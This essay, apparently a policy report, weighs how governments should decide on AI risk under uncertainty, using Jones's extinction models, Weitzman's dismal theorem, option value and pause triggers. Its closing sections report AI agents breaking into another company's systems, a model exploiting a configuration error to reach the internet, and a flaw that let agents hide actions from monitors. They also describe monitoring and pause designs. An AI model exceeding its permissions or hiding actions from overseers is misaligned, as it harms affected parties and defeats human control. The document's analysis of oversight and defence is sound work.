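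Critics will say that nobody can tell 50% from 60% here, so government policy shouldn't depend on the difference. The Bayesian can answer that she estimates preparing and halting to be almost equally good, so she expects to lose little by choosing the wrong one. Her estimate already includes the cases in which a mistake would do serious harm. Her answer is convincing only if the weights are reasonable and the list of models leaves out nothing important, and evidence may not settle whether either is true.

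Her method at least always gives an answer, and it makes her assumptions easy to dispute one at a time. One assumption is that full speed would lead to a loss of 100 in an explosion. If that loss were 10,000 and preparation still limited it to 12, full speed would be best only if the chance of an explosion were below about 0.02%.

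## Should the most extreme outcomes decide the matter?

Raising the assumed loss from 100 to 10,000 makes the government far more cautious, without any new evidence that an explosion is likely. People who think AI could end humanity, or bring almost unlimited wealth, can assume much larger losses or gains. If the stakes are large enough, even a very unlikely outcome can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

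### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones, whose idea production function underlies most models of the feedback loop, has also modelled the choice between growth and safety. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) models a society that chooses how many years to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and brings a chance δ that everyone dies. Jones sets g at 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and tries 1% and 2% for δ, which he calls "completely made up" values.

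The value of the extra consumption depends on the utility function, which gives the worth of a year of life, u, at consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Death has a utility of 0, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility never exceeds ū.

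Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and utility at 6, because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so they consume in a year. As people get richer, they have more to lose from extinction and less to gain from further growth. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth g/δ times annual consumption, or 10 times if δ is 1%.

| γ | Annual risk | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
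|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

Logarithmic utility can justify accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction, reckless as that looks, in exchange for consumption 55 times as high. That increase raises utility from 6 to 10. If extinction counts as zero, a 67% chance of 10 has an expected utility of 6.7, which is higher than the 6 guaranteed by avoiding the risk.

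If the annual risk δ doubles to 2%, the same society should never switch the AI on. If δ halves to 0.5%, it should use the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%, so a lower annual risk leads to a higher total risk. Nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of two, which makes the logarithmic version a poor guide to policy.

### Infinite consumption and longer lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single chance of extinction when society adopts the AI. He then calculates the highest chance worth accepting, including for a singularity that makes consumption immediately infinite.

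If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, people should accept a risk of at most 1/7, because a 6/7 chance of 7 is worth 6. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. With his discounting, that growth is worth the same as a constant utility of 6.5, so the singularity adds only 0.5 and the highest acceptable risk is 0.5/7, or 7.1%.

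| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the mortality | Singularity and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable to reach it. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

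The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. When γ is 2, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%, far more than infinite consumption would. The decision therefore depends more on whether AI would cure diseases than on whether growth has a singularity.

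Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people stop discounting the future, because an endless future is at stake. If it does, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, partly because lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. When he instead fixes the number of births and doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk is at most 50%.

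These limits compare adopting AI with never adopting it. If the risk is 5% today and two years of safety work would cut it to 2%, a society with a limit of 7.1% should still wait. Jones mentions the option of delay but doesn't model it. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that, and they should accept less risk than the limits in the table.

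### What to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on making AI safer, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

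By the same arithmetic, spending 1% of GDP a year for 20 years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. In his full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% is justified in most of the cases he tries, even when he gives no weight to future generations. The weak point is that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to prevent catastrophes, so the case for acting doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on an argument that counts everyone who might ever live, because that argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

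### The dismal theorem

Jones assumes a probability of extinction. The economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when nobody knows how fast the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets worse. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under certain conditions, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption is infinite, so people should give up almost anything now to insure against catastrophe. The expected loss is also infinite under similar conditions.

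Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If we know how wide the curve is, extreme collapses are so unlikely that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be wider than it looks. When we average over the possible widths, the middle of the curve hardly changes, but the tails get fatter. The probability of a collapse then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with that size.

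For example, suppose the probability of a collapse falls with the tenth power of its size, and γ is 2. A collapse of size 10 on the logarithmic scale leaves people with 1/22,000 of today's consumption. A collapse of size 20 is about a thousand times less likely, but an extra unit of consumption is 485 million times as valuable after it as after the smaller collapse. Each worse collapse therefore adds more to the expected value of that extra unit than the last, and the total has no limit. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough for the total to be finite.

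Weitzman's key condition therefore requires more than the possibility of a catastrophe. The harm must have no limit, and it must grow faster than the probability shrinks.

Nobody can live on 1/22,000 of today's consumption, so Weitzman adds a minimum level of consumption below which society dies. He derives it from the value people place on survival. The result is now finite, but it depends heavily on that value. If a life-ending catastrophe has a 0.5% probability and survival is worth 1,000 times today's consumption, his formula implies that people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. If survival is worth 100 times today's consumption, the figure is 33%.

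### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem's assumptions were too special to overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even when the chance of a collision is 10^−1,000,000. But real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

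He also shows that a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version, the probability density of a very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is infinite only if γ is at least k + 2. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and γ is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and γ is 3.5. A firm upper limit on the uncertain quantity can also keep the expected loss finite. Nordhaus uses ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C.

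His most useful objection for a government is that the theorem does not include a choice of policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their danger would not affect what the government should do, however large the expected loss.

Weitzman answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepts that economists can easily remove the infinity, but says the answer still depends on "obscure details" of how they do it. The gap between 33% and 83% supports him. Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't make cost-benefit analysis impossible, but a finite answer can still depend almost entirely on a guess.

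The theorem doesn't apply directly to models of AI growth. Uncertainty about r can make the average wait for a singularity infinite, but a long wait isn't an infinite loss. Infinite consumption is a gain, and its value is finite if utility has an upper limit. In Jones's models, people lose everything they have if they go extinct, but that loss is also finite as long as they discount the future. The stakes become infinite only with a further assumption, such as an endless future that isn't discounted.

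### Precaution on both sides

Weitzman described his theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle" and wondered whether taking it literally would freeze all progress. The precautionary principle has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

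The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precaution itself. Halting AI, for example, could prolong diseases that AI would have helped cure. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI halved death rates, having it a year sooner would postpone about 30 million deaths, or 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today and treating all deaths alike, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A delay may well achieve that, but we can't establish that it is justified using a principle that considers only one of the two dangers.

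In "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006), Sunstein defends a narrower rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against the worst cases. His reasons are that people often fail to appreciate the expected harm of a catastrophe, that politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits, and that sometimes there is no basis for assigning probabilities. When there is no such basis, he sees a place for maximin, the rule of choosing the least bad worst case, but he also wants regulators to consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

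In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner further limits maximin to cases where people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes from the alternatives. He also requires the threats to be realistic. People who are already rich may meet the condition about gains if AI offers them only more consumption, but they clearly don't if it would double their lifespans. Maximin is therefore much easier to defend when a dangerous AI would only make people richer than when it would also cure their diseases.

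### Pascal's mugging

Gardiner's demand for realistic threats also guards against a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge repayment by magic. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. If the mugger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is a thousand days, and Pascal should hand over the wallet. The mugger can make up for any further doubt by promising more days.

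Letting the most extreme outcomes decide can justify any policy on AI. A tiny chance that AI destroys a future with trillions of people could justify any sacrifice to stop it. The same reasoning could justify taking any risk to build AI if there is a tiny chance that it brings limitless happiness.

An upper limit on utility blocks part of this argument. If infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7, a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies an extinction risk of at most about one in six million. But the limit applies only to the value of each person's life, so the mugger can promise a larger population instead.

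We could also ignore every probability below some threshold. Weitzman objects that such cutoffs are arbitrary. They can also make us overlook real danger. If we ignored chances below one in 100,000, we would dismiss a thousand separate threats with a one-in-a-million chance each, even though together they add up to about one in a thousand.

When a possibility has no evidence behind it, there is usually an opposite possibility that has none either. AI might cause extinction in some way that nobody can describe, but halting AI might do so too, perhaps by leaving people without a defence they turn out to need. The two chances may not be equal, but without evidence about either, a government has no reason to think that one is larger. The enormous stakes therefore give it no reason to prefer halting AI or continuing.

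### Mechanisms and evidence

Understanding how a disaster would happen can show which choice makes it more likely. Weitzman compared possible catastrophes in this way. He worried less about genetically modified crops because countless mutations have already occurred in nature, which gives some reason to expect that artificial genes won't take over in the wild. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit Earth. He listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of other possible catastrophes, but thought climate change more worrying than any of them.

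Self-improving AI has no long safety record and no known natural check that would keep it harmless, so a specific danger should be taken seriously once someone has described how it could happen. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has two such dangers in mind. Someone could use AI to create a weapon such as an engineered virus, or a superintelligent AI could wipe people out, perhaps without malice. Researchers can test steps in both scenarios, such as whether AI helps people make dangerous viruses and whether AI systems stay under human control. If the evidence contradicts a step, that scenario should count for less.

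Forecasts of infinite consumption should not decide the matter, because they come from extending an equation beyond the point where modellers think it applies. Several years of very fast growth could happen through a known mechanism, and evidence about r and bottlenecks helps us judge how likely that is.

The catastrophic risk that many AI researchers estimate is also far too high to count as Pascal's mugging. Over half of those in the survey Alexander cites put it at 10% or more, though their estimates cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A 10% chance of extinction alone would be above Jones's limit of 7.1% for a singularity that only makes people richer, but well below his limit of about 30% for one that also halves mortality. A government would then need to know how likely AI is to lengthen lives and how much a delay would lower the risk.

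## Which policies hold up across many futures, and what can be done now?

A government that can't say how likely AI is to lengthen lives, or how much a delay would lower the risk, can still test which of its policies would work across a wide range of assumptions about both. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this in the early 2000s called Robust Decision Making. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when experts and decision makers are both sure to be surprised. He would rather they compare several models, keep learning and work out policies in discussion with the public.

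### How the method works

Analysts first agree with the government on four lists: the policies open to it, the quantities it can neither control nor predict, the relations that connect these to results, and the measures of success. They then use a computer to work out how each policy performs in thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities, without having to assign any future a probability. The analysts look for the conditions under which a policy fails, revise the policy and test it again. They also choose signposts, observable events that would show that those conditions are approaching.

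In an invented example simple enough to solve by hand, a government wants emergency measures in place before AI progress is ten times as fast as it was when AI took over all AI research. It doesn't know the feedback parameter r, which could be anything from 0.8 to 2, or how long the measures take to set up, which could be 6 to 36 months. In the standard model, with the same starting speed as before, progress is twice as fast after 3.2/(r − 1) months and ten times as fast after 5.8/(r − 1) months.

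One policy is to start at once. Another is to start when progress has doubled in speed, which leaves 2.6/(r − 1) months.

| r | Longest workable set-up time, starting at once | Longest workable set-up time, starting when progress has doubled in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | No limit | No limit |
| 1.07 | 83 months | 37 months |
| 1.2 | 29 months | 13 months |
| 1.386 | 15 months | 6.7 months |
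| 1.89 | 6.5 months | 2.9 months |

If the measures take two years to set up, starting immediately fails when r exceeds about 1.24, and waiting for the doubling fails when r exceeds about 1.11. A minister can discuss these thresholds with her advisers without settling on a probability that r exceeds either one.

The next step is to revise the policies so that the government could do the slow work now, such as passing laws and hiring staff, and leave a costly three-month last stage until progress has doubled in speed. This works in nearly every future in which starting everything now works. The exceptions are futures with an r above about 1.86, in which three months is too long. If progress never speeds up, the government never pays for the last stage.

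The revised policy still fails if the slow work takes too long. The government could choose simpler measures or obtain the power to pause research. A six-month pause adds six months to every limit, so with an r of 1.89 the government would have 12.5 months instead of 6.5 if it started at once.

A doubling in speed is a poor signpost by itself, because it can happen even when r is below 1. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic might already have triggered this signpost, although people still directed most of the research. The government would do better to combine speed with a measure of how much of the research AI does.

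### Proposals for AI, and results elsewhere

RAND has used the method on real problems outside AI. In "Adapting to a Changing Colorado River" (2013), David Groves and colleagues tested plans for the river against many possible climates and levels of demand. They found that the Lake Mead reservoir was most likely to fall too low if the river's long-run flow dropped below 15 million acre-feet a year and its average flow over an eight-year drought dropped below 13 million. Water managers can watch for both conditions.

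For AI, there are so far mainly proposals. One would simulate AI developers, regulators and the public as separate actors, each with its own rules of behaviour. The uncertain quantities would include the pace of AI progress, the number of secret laboratories and the public's willingness to push back. The policies would include audits, licences and monitoring of the chip supply. A search program would look for combinations of policies where any improvement on one measure of success would mean doing worse on another, then test them in tens of thousands of futures. The proposal is presented as rough and preliminary, and contains no working model.

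A 2026 proposal would give policy institutes such a model, which their staff could adapt to their own plans. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The futures would cover events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where the right response depends on whether the chip factories survive and how many chips the United States has stockpiled. The author warns that institutes sharing a model may all make the same mistake, and that AI companies could use it to predict what their critics will do. Signposts may also come too late when the people who could see them have reasons to keep them secret.

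RAND's recent work on AI applies the idea without the simulation. Sarma and colleagues look for measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) compares four hypothetical futures that he wrote himself. Both rely on reasoned judgement rather than a search through thousands of futures for the conditions under which a policy fails.

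### What the method can't remove

The share of futures in which a policy fails depends on the ranges the analysts choose. If every combination of r and set-up time in the example counts equally, starting at once fails in about 55% of futures. If the analysts cap r at 1.4 instead of 2, it fails in 19%. Like Tadepalli's 49%, these shares are not probabilities. The condition for failure is more useful because it is the same in both cases: a set-up time above 5.8/(r − 1) months.

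Analysts also have to choose the equations. With an r of 1.386, measures that take two years to set up arrive nine months late in the standard model, but in time in a model whose feedback loop has a three-month delay. Analysts should run both models, but they can't run one that nobody has thought of. They also have to decide what counts as good enough, which is the difficulty with any rule that asks for a good-enough result.

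The method is most useful when it exposes a weakness that the government can fix. If two policies fail in different futures, it can't show which policy is better, because that depends on which futures are more likely or how bad each failure would be.

### When waiting pays

The revised policy in the example leaves part of the work until later because the government expects to learn something first. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open in this way has a value of its own, which economists call option value, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. For example, someone who dams a valley can't get it back if it later turns out to have been worth more undisturbed, while someone who leaves it alone can still build the dam.

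Suppose the government can either let AI research go ahead at full speed or halt it. Going ahead is worth 10 without an explosion and −100 with one. Halting is worth −5 if there would have been an explosion. At a 5% chance of an explosion, going ahead now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Suppose the government can instead wait for a warning, at a cost of 2 in delayed benefits. If no warning comes, it goes ahead. If one does, it halts research and ends up with −5, as if it had halted at the start. Let q be the chance that a warning comes in time when there is going to be an explosion, and assume for now that there are no false alarms. Waiting is then worth

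0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−5q − 102(1 − q)) = 2.5 + 4.85q

This is more than 4.5 only if q is above about 41%. With a poor warning system, the government takes a loss from the delay and then usually makes the same mistake.

At other probabilities, q has to meet two conditions, because waiting must also be better than halting at once.

| Chance of an explosion | q needed for waiting to beat going ahead | q needed for waiting to beat halting |
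|---|---|---|
| 2% | Never enough | 0% |
| 5% | 41% | 0% |
| 10% | 21% | 26% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 7% | 81% |

A higher chance of an explosion makes it easier to justify not going ahead, but harder to justify relying on a warning. If the chance is 20%, a government whose warning system works half the time should halt rather than wait for a warning.

False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the government wrongly halts research in 10% of the cases with no explosion, q has to be above 57% for waiting to be worthwhile at a 5% chance of an explosion. If it does so in more than about 38% of those cases, even a warning system that never misses an explosion isn't worth the delay.

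Competition has a similar effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the warning would come in time, but an even chance that a rival country goes ahead and causes the explosion anyway. The warning then has only a 40% chance of preventing the loss, and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

Good preparation can make waiting unnecessary. If preparing while research continues is worth 8 without an explosion and −12 with one, as in the original example, its expected value is 7 when the chance of an explosion is 5%. Waiting is better only if q is above 93%. If preparation hardly works, so that the loss in an explosion is 90, its expected value falls to 3.1 and the choice is again between going ahead and waiting.

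Arrow and Fisher's planner can learn about the valley without building anything, but much of the evidence about AI comes from building it. A government that stopped all research might therefore learn little while it waited. Continuing research on a smaller scale is often a better way to wait. Option value can also count against halting research, because deaths that AI could have prevented are irreversible too.

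The same reasoning helps the student who is deciding whether to go to law school. Waiting a year makes sense if she expects to learn something about AI by then that could change her mind. If she would enrol whatever she learned, waiting would only delay her by a year.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the government's problem as an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If policymakers wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

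In the example, the dilemma is how much evidence a government should require before it acts. Acting on weaker evidence raises the chance of a warning in time but also leads to more false alarms. Only better measurement can improve one without making the other worse. The report mentions two approaches that companies and governments have begun to use. Under one, new evidence of danger triggers specific safety measures. Under the other, developers have to show that a model is safe before they release it, so a lack of evidence delays the release.

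The better approach depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking for proof of safety is reasonable when a delay of a few weeks does little harm and a bad release could not be undone. It is much harder to justify for every small change to a model, because the delays add up and few of the changes are dangerous.

### Measures that need no warning

Some measures are worth taking even if no warning ever comes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for such measures in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they reject drastic policies based on the prospect of sudden superintelligence. But they accept that policymakers can't be sure who is right, so they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, for instance by funding research on risks and tracking AI failures.

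Their main recommendation is resilience, which is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a government can help software developers use AI to find security flaws in their own code, which is useful at any speed of progress. They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these create single points of failure.

Jackson argues that resilience is also a competitive advantage. Suppose one country gains 10 units of benefit a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents and disruption, while another starts two years later, gains the same and loses only 2. The second country catches up eight years after the first one started, and then pulls ahead. Jackson's four futures all assume large benefits and differ only in the type and scale of the risks, so they can't show how valuable resilience is if AI brings little benefit. The argument also fails if a two-year lead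 is enough for the first country to dominate the other, which is one of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to national security. It draws on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry, and recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy explicitly does not restrict the pace of AI progress. It would keep options open whatever course AI took, but it does little to address a loss of control over AI at home.

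Sarma and colleagues give the best account of the downsides of preparation. If transformative AI comes only in 2050, money spent in the 2020s on technical experts and on testing AI systems still has some use. But badly designed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries it prevents. Sarma and colleagues also warn that anyone can defend almost any spending on precautions by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They therefore prioritise measures that build a government's ability to understand AI, which is useful under almost any forecast.

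Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of each policy to the evidence it needs. Security measures should respond to the capabilities of AI systems before anyone deploys them. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear, but the system for delivering it takes years to build, so it has to exist beforehand. They admit that many of their preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines.

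Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from those shorter timelines. They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, decades of progress will be compressed into years or months. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not all of these decisions can be left to more capable future AI systems, because some will come before AI can help with them.

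They disagree deeply with Narayanan and Kapoor about the future, but both views support early work on defences against engineered viruses. The disagreement matters more for rules on resources in space, which are urgent to write only if there is a fast explosion and can wait if progress is slow.

Chan and colleagues compare how much AI could speed up attack and defence, which is a good test of which defences to build first. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. In cyberspace, both attack and defence could move at the speed of AI. A government with limited money should therefore start with defences that depend on factories, staff and laws, because AI can do least to speed those up later.

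### Triggers

Many AI companies rely on commitments that take effect when a model reaches a measured level of capability. These commitments are meant to solve the evidence dilemma by postponing costly safeguards until tests show that a model is dangerous enough to need them. Governments could do the same. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing plans that assume slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

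The second threshold may be close if Anthropic's figure of 26% is right. But a threshold is easy to dispute when it is measured by the company it would restrain.

Sarma and colleagues also advise against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and quickly exceeded tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically each time. People dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. That is a good reason to keep the response flexible, but a government that promises only to reassess can keep reassessing until it is too late. It could commit to a temporary measure, such as a 30-day pause in scaling, and use that time to decide what to do next.

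### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the pledge was meant for exactly the times when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic was free to withdraw it.

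OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. This was a smaller-scale case of waiting in order to learn. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its "Path to Astra" (2026).

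OpenAI's existing rules had not been enough. Its monitoring focused on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The company said it needed to go beyond its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the framework just after finding that Astra might have reached a critical threshold. A trigger loses much of its value if people have to work out the response after it is reached.

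OpenAI's new monitoring system is a better design. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious behaviour. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. Under this rule, OpenAI accepts many false alarms to stop real breaches quickly, which makes sense because a paused run can be restarted with little loss. A national halt would be far more disruptive, so a government would need stronger evidence before ordering one.

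Despite the improvements, another failure followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which cites the company's 23 October announcement.

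A day before that announcement, METR and the research group Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

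These events show that a leading company will interrupt valuable work after a visible failure. They are weaker evidence that it would stop before a failure, although OpenAI did tighten its controls on Astra because of a capability assessment. Both training pauses were short responses to security problems, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end them. A company whose research was suddenly going three times as fast, with no incident to explain to the public, would have much less reason to stop.

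### Slowing down together

In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

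This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's decision in February, since a company that won't pause alone for fear of losing its lead can still want everyone to slow down. But the step Anthropic took alone gives outsiders information without slowing anything. Slowing down together depends on others, including companies and countries that may see an opportunity in their rivals' restraint.

In the standard model, halving the pace of progress at every level of software doubles the time it takes to reach any given level. With an r of 1.386, a government that had 15 months to set up its measures would have 30. A slower pace is therefore valuable even to someone who doesn't know r, as long as people use the extra time. But a slower pace also delays medical and other benefits, whether or not an explosion was ever likely.

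Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to prepare ways to slow AI development and use them as evidence emerges. They don't call for an immediate slowdown. A government could make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. It could also arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads, and require companies to run some tests on computers cut off from outside networks.

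Chan and colleagues recognise that such powers are dangerous too. A government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. It might also provoke a rival state that fears being left behind. They therefore recommend research on how countries could verify an agreement, warnings between governments about incidents, and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. To guard against abuse at home, they suggest disclosing more about the AI systems that governments use and giving citizens AI tools for detecting unlawful conduct.

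Verification will take years to develop, so a government that may want an agreement in 2028 needs to fund the research now. The research costs little compared with a slowdown, and it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

Reporting rules can start sooner. Chan and colleagues want companies to give governments and outside auditors standard figures on how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. The spending figures would help estimate r. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide to give AI more research work. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants.

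In the waiting example, every ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a timely warning is worth about 0.49, a quarter of the loss from the delay. If the chance of an explosion is 5%, raising the chance of a timely warning from 30% to 60% changes the best choice from going ahead to waiting. Auditors could also check whether a company had fixed its safeguards before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research were unable to confirm this in October.
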